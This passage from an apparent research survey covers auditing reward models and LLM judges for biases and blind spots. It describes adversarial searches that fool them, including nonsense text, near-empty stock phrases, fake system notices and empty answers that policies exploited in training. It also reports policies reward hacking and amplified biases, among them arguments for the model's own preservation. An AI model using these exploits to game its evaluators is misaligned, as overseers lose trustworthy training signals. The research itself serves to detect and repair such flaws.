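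Variation can partly make up for this, as it did with triple spacing. The researchers compared three versions of the search, each testing 320 candidates in total, over one, three or five rounds. The five-round search did best and the single-round search worst, judged by the strength and variety of the biases found. But the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any confirmed biases, so the ranking could change in a repeat.

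### Rewrites that change more than one thing

A rewriting model often changes more than the auditor asked for. In one test, Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, but it also corrected their spelling. The score of one review full of typos rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which makes it look as if the reward model penalizes initial vowels.

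Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns the rewritten review back into one that begins with a vowel, and the auditor compares the two rewrites, ignoring the original. Both rewrites are spelled correctly and score −5.6, so the apparent effect disappears. As the researchers added typos to the reviews that began with vowels, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate moved away from zero.

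The side effects cancel if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrequested changes in both directions and those changes affect the score equally with or without the attribute. Length may not meet the first condition, because a model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. The finding that length bias is mostly an artifact is therefore less certain than the result on vowels.

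To save money, Wang and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original answer instead of with a second rewrite, so side effects of rewriting do not cancel. They told the rewriter to leave existing mistakes alone, and they used three rewriting models to expose edits peculiar to one. Comparing the three models caught some false leads. Long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini wrote them, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 when the other two models did. The comparison would not catch a habit that all three share, such as improving the grammar. A language model that saw the pairs without the instructions described the changed attribute correctly, or nearly so, about 93% of the time, which suggests that the intended change was usually the most obvious one.

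### Biases in five reward models

Finding a bias is more useful if the developer can remove it before training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and strong, for biases chosen in advance. They then tried one simple correction on all of them.

The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. The oldest model chose correctly more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, chose correctly less often when it was padded. They had acquired the opposite bias and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer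 over a long correct one.

All five models also penalized hedging. They preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. In multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct option also affected their judgments.

The correction works inside the reward model, which converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers average the lists for answers with the attribute, do the same for answers without it, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction p of length 1. They then remove that direction from every new answer before the model scores it:

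h_new = h − (p · h) p

This requires no retraining. It significantly reduced the length and hedging biases and reduced position bias in three of the five models. With all corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Removing a bias does not always improve selection much. In best-of-64 on mathematics problems, the length correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The original correlation was small, so it probably changed few of the choices.

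The correction worked less well on sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. The researchers took only questions that the reward model judged correctly without a suggestion from the user, then added one and kept the candidate answers the same. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement made them less likely to favor wrong suggestions, but it also made them less likely to favor correct ones or caused other problems. Agreement with the user seems to share a direction with information that the model needs to judge the answer.

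The other bias that Fein and colleagues class as resistant is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The evidence for it is weaker because it comes from correlations across unmatched answers, which may differ in quality as well as style. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

### The judge as the standard

The condition J(A) < 0.5 discards any attribute that the judge also favors, so a bias that both models share never appears in the results. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) show in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that this could hide an important bias, sycophancy. They made counterfactual pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per attribute. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while the LLM judges, which included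 GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. If one of these LLMs had been the judge, even a reward model's strong preference for sycophancy would not have counted as a bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may do better, but Wang and colleagues did not check its preferences against human ratings. Some people might also disagree with its preference against suggesting professional help to a distressed user.

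The human votes also show that a large preference is not necessarily a fault. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time but disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority in more than half of the pairs.

To keep the judge's taste from affecting the results, *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in LLM judges using questions with objectively correct answers. A larger "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to show a known bias, such as extra length. Whenever the judge under test picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate. The teacher reads these explanations and names new candidate biases. To validate a candidate, it adds the attribute to every wrong answer in a second dataset and checks whether the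 judge makes more mistakes. The result is an error rate, which a blind-spot map needs, whereas R(A) is only a difference in score.

The method reported between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small judges, and the validated biases raised their error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. These counts are probably too high, because a candidate bias passes if the error rate rises at all, so an attribute with no effect has roughly an even chance of passing. The judge with 48 biases was also the smallest, and it was close to guessing even on the unaltered answers.

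Length may also explain much of the effect. In a check on two judges, the rewritten answers raised the error rate by about 21 points, but by only about 2 points after the researchers cut them back to roughly their original length. Lai and colleagues take the remaining 2 points as evidence that length is not the key factor, though the result also fits the view that the extra text caused most of the increase. The check cannot settle the matter because cutting an answer short can make it worse in other ways.

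Some of these biases carry over to stronger judges. The researchers took ten biases found in the smallest judge, used them to rewrite wrong answers, and kept the pairs that misled a 32-billion-parameter model whichever answer came first. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of the pairs that remained after human checks. Because of this selection, the figure does not estimate how often such biases mislead GPT-4o in general. The result does suggest that an auditor can look for candidate biases with a cheap judge and test them on an expensive one.

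Many prompts have no objectively correct answer, so people have to set the standard. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer and name the features behind the gap. They test each feature by adding it to the low-scoring answer and removing it from the high-scoring one. Between 38% and 48% of the suggested features moved the score as predicted both times, depending on the reward model and the explainer. If each change in score were a coin toss, 25% would pass both tests, so one pass is weak evidence that a feature affects the score.

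A feature counts as a potential bias only if it passes both tests and the reward model's choice between the two original answers contradicts the human choice. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the method identified six biases, including padding, more formal wording, repetition of the user's own details, and precise-looking confidence ranges. He and colleagues then added such features to rejected answers and retrained the reward model to keep ranking those answers lower. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the named biases accounted for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

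Unlike the stronger-judge method, this use of human preferences doesn't isolate the attribute, because people compare two whole answers. A person may have rejected the high-scoring answer for a factual error unrelated to its formal wording. Votes on the counterfactual pairs themselves, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, test the attribute directly. With three votes on each of 100 pairs per bias, checking all ten biases confirmed in Skywork-V2-8B would take 3,000 votes. For an attribute such as invented details, voters would also need time and sources to check the facts.

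## Adversarial search and repair of reward models

A counterfactual pair can test an attribute only after a person or a language model has thought of it. An *adversarial search* doesn't need a list of attributes. The auditor trains a second policy only to write bad answers that the reviewer scores highly, then looks at what it has learned to write. This imitates the optimization that the real policy will carry out later. The developer can use the answers to retrain the reviewer before training the real policy.

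### Adv-RM's objective

Training the second policy on the reviewer's score alone does not work well, because many of the ways to raise a decent reviewer's score also make the answer better. The search needs some signal that an answer is bad, and asking people about every attempt would be far too slow. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, get this signal from a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains the attacking policy to maximize

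R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. R₁ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from the second model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the average score the target gives to the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The weight λ is usually above 1, and the researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12. If an answer misses the threshold, the attacker instead receives the target's score minus a large constant, so it always does better by reaching the threshold first.

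The invented scores below show what each part does, with a threshold of 0.

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Objective with λ = 1 | Objective with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and the target is more enthusiastic | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Bad, and only the target accepts it | 0.8 | −2.0 | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| Bad, and neither model accepts it | −0.5 | −3.0 | 2.5 | 29.5, but below the threshold |
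| Bad, and both models accept it | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −18.0 |

With λ = 1, the attacker would do best by writing the good answer, which both models score highly but not equally. A large λ gives much more weight to a low score from the second model. The threshold then rules out the answer that both models score low, which would otherwise win even though neither model overrates it.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the method's parts by removing them one at a time, using a large reward model as the reference standard. The full method succeeded on 93% of prompts, where success meant that the target scored the answer above average and the reference standard put it in roughly the bottom 5%. Success fell to 16% with equal weights on the two models and to zero without the threshold. Removing the last step, which discards answers on which the two models disagree no more than usual, lowered success to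 73%.

### What the search found

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models of the time. Four people compared adversarial answers with other answers to the same prompts, without knowing which method had produced each one. An attack succeeded if the targeted reward model scored the adversarial answer higher but the human judges preferred the other one. For comparison, the researchers also overoptimized a policy in the ordinary way, by training it against the targeted model for three times as long as the training that gave the best results.

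| Target | Ordinary overoptimization, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from 50 examples per method, so most have a standard error of five or six percentage points. They are not false-positive rates for the starting distribution, because a trained attacker wrote the answers. Ordinary overoptimization did poorly because the policy mostly kept writing good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. As the last column shows, an auditor who used Llama 405B as the reference standard would have concluded that the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model usually failed, but people confirmed that it succeeded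 in 83% of cases.

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models. The method partly guarantees this, because the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model served as the second model in the attacks on the other two targets, so the search steered away from answers it scored highly. This helps reconcile the weak transfer with the finding that AI models share many of their ordinary errors.

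Disagreement between reward models was a sign of low quality on the attacker's outputs, but not on ordinary ones. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed and compared their disagreement with the score from a much larger reward model. The correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's outputs and −0.05 on ordinary outputs. Some developers subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward during training, but this penalty is mostly noise while the policy still writes ordinary answers.

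### Nonsense answers

Adv-RM's attacker starts as a normal language model and writes mostly readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. In one version of its attack, a language model writes an answer, and a fixed random substitution replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with another. The reward model scores the resulting nonsense, and reinforcement learning updates the attacker to raise the score. This search needs no second reward model to identify bad answers, because the answers are obviously bad.

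The main target was Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues had searched for biases. Zhang and colleagues counted a success whenever nonsense scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Before optimization, this happened for 9 of 800 answers, or about 1%. After optimization, it happened for all 800, and the nonsense scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. On a second reward model, built on Qwen, the attack succeeded 93% of the time.

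A fixed probe would have missed nearly all of this. None of 800 random-token strings beat GPT-5 on the main target, which puts their success rate below 0.4% by the rule of three. Even a probe with the right kind of nonsense could have failed if its strings were too short. In another version of the attack, the full answers scored above 30, but the same answers cut to seven eighths of their length averaged about 7, well below GPT-5.

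These results are better evidence of how badly a reward model can fail than of what training will produce. An ordinary policy almost never writes such strings, so their exposure is close to zero. The attack also used no KL penalty, so a developer who trains with one and samples only readable text is unlikely to come across them.

### Near-empty answers

Policies do sometimes reach answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* how they found this problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The LLM judge kept accepting them, although it had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched.

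The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty answers. Some were blanks or punctuation marks, and the others were stock openings in several languages. They used five sets of questions, two on general reasoning and three on mathematics. The "worst" column below gives the highest rate for any single answer on any single set.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (kappa) |
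|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |

Agreement with people on ordinary answers did not reveal the problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often. A low average acceptance rate can also hide a blind spot. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, usually rejected near-empty answers, but it accepted one particular near-empty answer on 87% of the problems from a mathematics competition. Worst-case acceptance rates were 58% for Claude 4 and 37% for OpenAI's o1. All of these judges are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates should not be assumed to apply to current ones.

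Larger judges were not always safer. Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had few false positives and good agreement, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more near-empty answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the prompt worked better for mathematics, where the judge can compare the answer with the key. This reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 88% to zero on school mathematics problems, but only from 62% to 50% on one of the general reasoning sets.

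### Retraining on what a search finds

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject near-empty answers by adding examples to its training data. They had a language model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on these and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted the ten near-empty answers only 0.1% of the time, although none of them was in its training data. Its agreement with people was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

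Adv-RM's repair follows the same idea:

1. For each successful attack, pair the adversarial answer with one of the starting policy's better answers to the same prompt.
2. Label the starting policy's answer as preferred. No person checks the pair.
3. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the usual way. The repair mainly delayed the decline. In the controlled experiment, which used a larger reward model as the reference standard, the best quality that any policy reached rose only slightly. The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where the score rose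 from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Ordinary training of a reward model and a policy took 224 hours of GPU time. Each round of Adv-RM trains one attacker and one new reward model, which takes another 224 hours, so two rounds bring the total to 672 hours, three times the original.

Adding more adversarial examples doesn't always help. Bukharin and colleagues found that performance was best with about 1,000, and that larger numbers made the final policy worse. They suspect that the examples are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and an LLM judge preferred their answers, but strengthening the adversarial training from medium to high didn't significantly change the judge's preference.

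### Cheaper searches and searches over prompts

Training an attacker is expensive. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead steer a policy one token at a time. To find false positives, their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that has learned to prefer the answers people rejected. This policy proposes a few likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that maximizes

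r(x, text so far + token) + α log π(token)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy's probability for the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. To find false negatives, a well-behaved policy writes the answer and REFORM steers it toward low scores. Because reward models learn to score complete answers, the score of a half-finished one is only a rough guide.

Compared with random edits and with rewrites that change a named attribute, REFORM was better at finding good answers that the reward model underrated. It had no clear advantage at finding bad answers that the reward model overrated, which are the ones that training would reinforce.

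The repair used variants of 5% of the training pairs, chosen from those that the reward model ranked most confidently. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the retrained model on answers that another language model had padded, misspelled or filled with repeated phrases. On average it was more robust than the original, but not when harmful words were capitalized. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the repaired model is robust in general, since no search of this kind can generate every failure.

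Exposure depends on the policy as well as the reward model. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the two together. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic into a harmful request that sounds legitimate, then writes one harmful and one safe answer to it. ARES checks whether the policy gives a harmful answer and whether the reward model scores harmful answers highly. If only the policy fails, further training should correct it, because the reward model penalizes the harm. If only the reward model fails, the policy isn't yet producing the answers that the reward model would wrongly reward. If both fail, training will reinforce the harmful answers.

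The search first samples ingredients evenly, then raises the weight of any that contribute to a failure and of related ones. This made the later repair more effective than sampling evenly throughout. The repair fixes the reward model first and then trains the policy against the fixed version, because the original would keep rewarding some of the harmful answers.

Liang and colleagues tried this on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. After repair with 4,000 ARES examples, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. The same repair with 10,800 general-purpose safety examples raised the share of safe answers to 88%. Finding the failures took nine hours on eight GPUs, and the repair took four hours.

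### A judge repaired before training

These repairs would matter little if policies found other ways to exploit the reviewer. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested whether they do by training policies against an LLM judge before and after repair.

Their search gives a language model a question and collects likely continuations of up to seven tokens from the point where a solution would begin. It submits each continuation to a judge as a complete answer and keeps those that the judge accepts. The search uses no reinforcement learning. Unlike the nonsense answers, these are strings that a policy might plausibly write during training.

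In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge. This figure overstates the judges' weakness, because a question counts if any of up to several hundred strings works. The median success rate of a single string was 30%. Adding the strings to the end of a wrong solution was less effective than replacing the solution with them. It fooled the most vulnerable judge 58% of the time and the next most vulnerable 28%.

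Li and colleagues fine-tuned one judge, Qwen3-30B, to reject such strings. They then trained a small policy with half a billion parameters against the original and repaired judges, with ten runs per judge on each of two sets of mathematics problems. They called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. With the original judge, five of the ten runs collapsed on the harder set and three on the easier set. None collapsed with the repaired judge. On the harder set, the average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 655 to 42, and true accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%.

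The policies mostly exploited a flaw that the search had not found. Of the 13,190 wrong answers that the original judge accepted during training, 88% were empty. The search could not have found these, because each of its strings had at least one token. Only about 2% of the accepted wrong answers clearly imitated chat formatting, a type of answer that the search had found. The repair still reduced the number of accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74. A search can therefore lead to a useful repair even when it misses the flaw that the policy exploits. It is unclear how far this extends to larger policies. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers, so the larger policy still exploited the judge, but less.

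Li and colleagues showed that a badly chosen set of examples can make a judge worse. They repaired Omni-Judge, a model built to grade mathematics, using strings from some model families, then tested it on strings from others.

| Strings used for the repair | Accepts strings used in the search for repair data | Accepts strings from other model families |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| 10, spread over nine types | 0.1% | 4.0% |
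| 10, chosen because each fooled the judge most often | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| 50, mostly of two types | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| All 265, with equal weight on each type | 0.2% | 10.0% |

In two cases, the repaired judge was far more vulnerable to unfamiliar strings than it had been at the start. An auditor who retested it only with familiar strings would have missed this, because the repair looked nearly perfect on those strings in every case. Each row comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the exact figures could change if the run were repeated. On a second judge, whose strings were more evenly spread across types, the number of strings used for the repair hardly mattered.

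### When a second search finds nothing

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because Adv-RM could no longer fool the reward model. This could mean that no serious flaws were left or that the search could not find the remaining ones. The method's design makes the second explanation hard to rule out. If both reward models accept an invented citation, the objective is strongly negative (see the last row of the table of invented scores), so the attacker learns to avoid such answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss flaws that all its reward models share.

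Li and colleagues' results favor the second explanation for LLM judges. They tested Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge, which almost never accepted the original ten near-empty answers. At least one string from the larger collection fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the question set. Their own repairs had the same limitation. When they repeated the search on the repaired Omni-Judge and Qwen3-30B, they found no successful strings among 50 and 807 candidates, respectively. But the 3,954 new strings they found by running the search on two other models still fooled the repaired Omni-Judge 12% of the time.

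The failed search on Omni-Judge after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the same search had found very little before it. Most of the continuations that the original judge accepted contained the correct answer, so accepting them was not a mistake. Only 35 did not, and the judge accepted each of those on only one question.

General-Verifier is a clearer case of a judge that passed a search and failed in training. Strings found with other models fooled it on less than 4% of questions in every set, yet all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. The policies wrote solutions that broke off before giving an answer, and the judge generated the missing answer itself and approved it. Searching for short strings would not have revealed this. The results for this judge on near-empty answers also conflict. Li and colleagues report that the ten answers from Zhao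 and colleagues almost never fooled it, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured rates of up to 87%. The two teams may have used different prompts or read the verdict differently, which is one more reason to audit the exact setup that training will use.

For ARES, a second round of search found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. However, the second search used the same list of topics, personas, goals and tactics that supplied the training data for the repair. The rate includes failures of the policy as well as the reward model, so part of the drop could come from a policy that refuses more often. The remaining failures were of a different kind, often involving complex reasoning or requests on which people might disagree. Liang and colleagues say that their list may cover long conversations poorly and that ARES doesn't defend against attacks built from meaningless strings.

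A search that finds no flaws in a repaired reward model is more convincing if the attacker played no part in the repair and received at least as much optimization as the planned training run will use. The attacker's strength also matters for other kinds of reviewer, such as test suites, where stronger attackers find more flaws. As a further check, researchers can block one known flaw during a training run and see whether the policy moves on to another.

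### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

The policy can also serve as the attacker. In iterated training, the developer optimizes a policy against the reward model, collects new human preferences on that policy's outputs, retrains the reward model and starts again. The new labels cover the outputs that optimization has produced. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers.

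Overoptimization shrank from round to round but had not disappeared after four, and for most versions of the process the gains had faded after three. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable, but a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from bad behavior learned in an early round, even though the reward model had improved. A developer who finds a flaw after training may therefore need to discard the policy as well as repair the reviewer.

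Retraining can also create a blind spot that the human reviewers do not have. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering* with a policy they deliberately trained to link a harmless bias to quality. When a prompt contains a common phrase, the policy writes either a good answer that mentions "AI" or a poor answer that does not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human labelers, then ranks the answers by quality.

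Given pairs of similar answers with and without the keyword, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time. But its labels record only which answer is better, not why, and the better answers in the policy's output usually contained the keyword. A reward model trained on these labels preferred the answer with the keyword in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. Human labelers produced preference data with the same imbalance. Best-of-n sampling also amplified more harmful biases, including sexism, brand promotion and arguments for the model's own preservation.

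Iterated training did not solve the problem. In the second and third rounds, the keyword spread much as it had in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and was largely held back in the fifth, because by then both answers in most new pairs contained it and the labels no longer favored it. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Three kinds of reward model designed to resist reward hacking had a similar trade-off between bias and quality under reinforcement learning.

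Adv-RM's repair could have a related side effect, though Bukharin and colleagues did not test for it. The repair always labels the starting policy's answer as preferred, so the reward model may learn to favor any recurring trait of that policy's answers that the adversarial answers lack.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link between bias and quality arises in ordinary training. But a weak link was enough to cause some amplification. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise. In another test, the reward model learned the bias when only 5% of its training pairs linked the keyword to the better answer.

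An audit of the reviewer alone can miss this danger. Hahm and colleagues also ran best-of-n with four reward models that had not been trained on the policy's outputs. In pairs of similar answers, all four gave higher scores to those without the keyword, so a counterfactual test would have shown no bias toward it. Selection still made the keyword more common, because it appeared in the policy's good answers but not in its poor ones. To predict this before training, an auditor has to check whether the starting policy's answers with the flaw are better in other ways than those without it.

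## Training experiments against reward models and LLM judges

Most audits described so far examine only the reviewer. To test an audit's predictions, researchers have to train a policy against the audited reviewer and compare the results. They can also use these training runs to measure how far, how fast, and in what order blind spots spread, whereas the worst-case bounds only limit how far a blind spot could spread.

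### How true quality rises and falls

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before anyone measured it carefully, because human labels cost so much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as true quality. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, true quality followed these curves:

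- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL is four times as large as at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data up to best-of-1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to best-of-60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early.

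A developer could fit such a curve to a few best-of-n experiments and estimate when to stop optimizing. But the curve averages over everything the policy writes, so it does not show which flaw caused the decline. The reference standard was also a reward model, so the experiment could not detect errors that the large and small models shared.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in a benchmark that it ranks correctly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of randomly flipped labels, then treated each model in turn as the reference standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement, as scored by the reference model,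 was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies.

Accuracy on the policy's own answers was no better a guide overall in this study. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models that were accurate on benchmark answers but not on the policy's own answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The results may conflict because the two studies made their reward models inaccurate in different ways. This study flipped labels at random, which should not concentrate errors on one policy's answers, whereas Razin and colleagues trained their models on answers from different sources.

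They also found that a policy can learn slowly from a reward model that ranks answers perfectly. If the model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be right, but the policy gets almost no signal about which one to prefer. They built such a model by shrinking the gaps between the reference standard's scores. True quality rose more slowly with this model than with models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. The small gaps would not matter in best-of-n, where only the ranking determines which answer is chosen.

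Across the reward models tested, score variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement after one pass through the training data. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.40, partly because of the specially built model. Combining variance and accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and the best reward model for one policy was not always the best for another.

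Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, repeated the comparison with many more reward models. Across 113 of them, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven sets of tasks. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, where the score was mainly useful for identifying the poor ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some with higher scores did worse, mainly because they had started from a different version of the model than the policy had, even when both versions came from the same base model. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

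The benchmark ranking is also weak evidence of how a reward model behaves in the worst case, since Skywork-V2-8B ranked first even though it scored optimized nonsense above GPT-5's answers.

### Exposure as a forecast

Lyu and colleagues tried to forecast which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and an LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one. They drew on earlier studies for 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and text made to look like a system message.

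They measured a judge's false-positive rate for each flaw on 471 problems, and the policy's propensity by sampling 4,000 answers from it. Each training step used 256 answers, so they expressed exposure as the expected number of flawed answers that earn a reward in one step:

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

Two of their runs show why both factors matter. Both runs used the same judge, and each starting policy had learned two of three flaws: a boast that it had used "advanced algorithms", an empty claim that theorems prove the answer, and a fake system notice.

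| Run | Flaw | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boast | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Empty claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| 2 | Empty claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| 2 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

For the boast, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. The judge accepted the empty claim of proof most often in both runs, so an auditor who used only false-positive rates would have predicted it both times and been wrong about the first run. Using only propensity would have given the wrong prediction for the second run.

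Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. From earlier runs, the researchers had worked out that it begins at about step 281 / exposure^1.03, which predicts step 82 for the first run and step 84 for the second. Exploitation began somewhat sooner in both, but within the 90% range they had recorded beforehand.

### The seeding design and the 36 runs

The policy rarely produces any of these flaws on its own, so the researchers raised its propensities by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with flawed ones. To vary propensity independently of the false-positive rate, they split the 14 flaws at random into three groups and rotated the doses among the groups. Each dose in the table is the share of training examples that each flaw in the group replaced.

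| Starting policy | Group A (5 flaws) | Group B (5 flaws) | Group C (4 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Second | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Third | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Every flaw appears at every dose, while a given judge's false-positive rate for each flaw stays the same. If those rates alone determined which flaw won, the same flaw would win against a given judge regardless of the run's starting policy.

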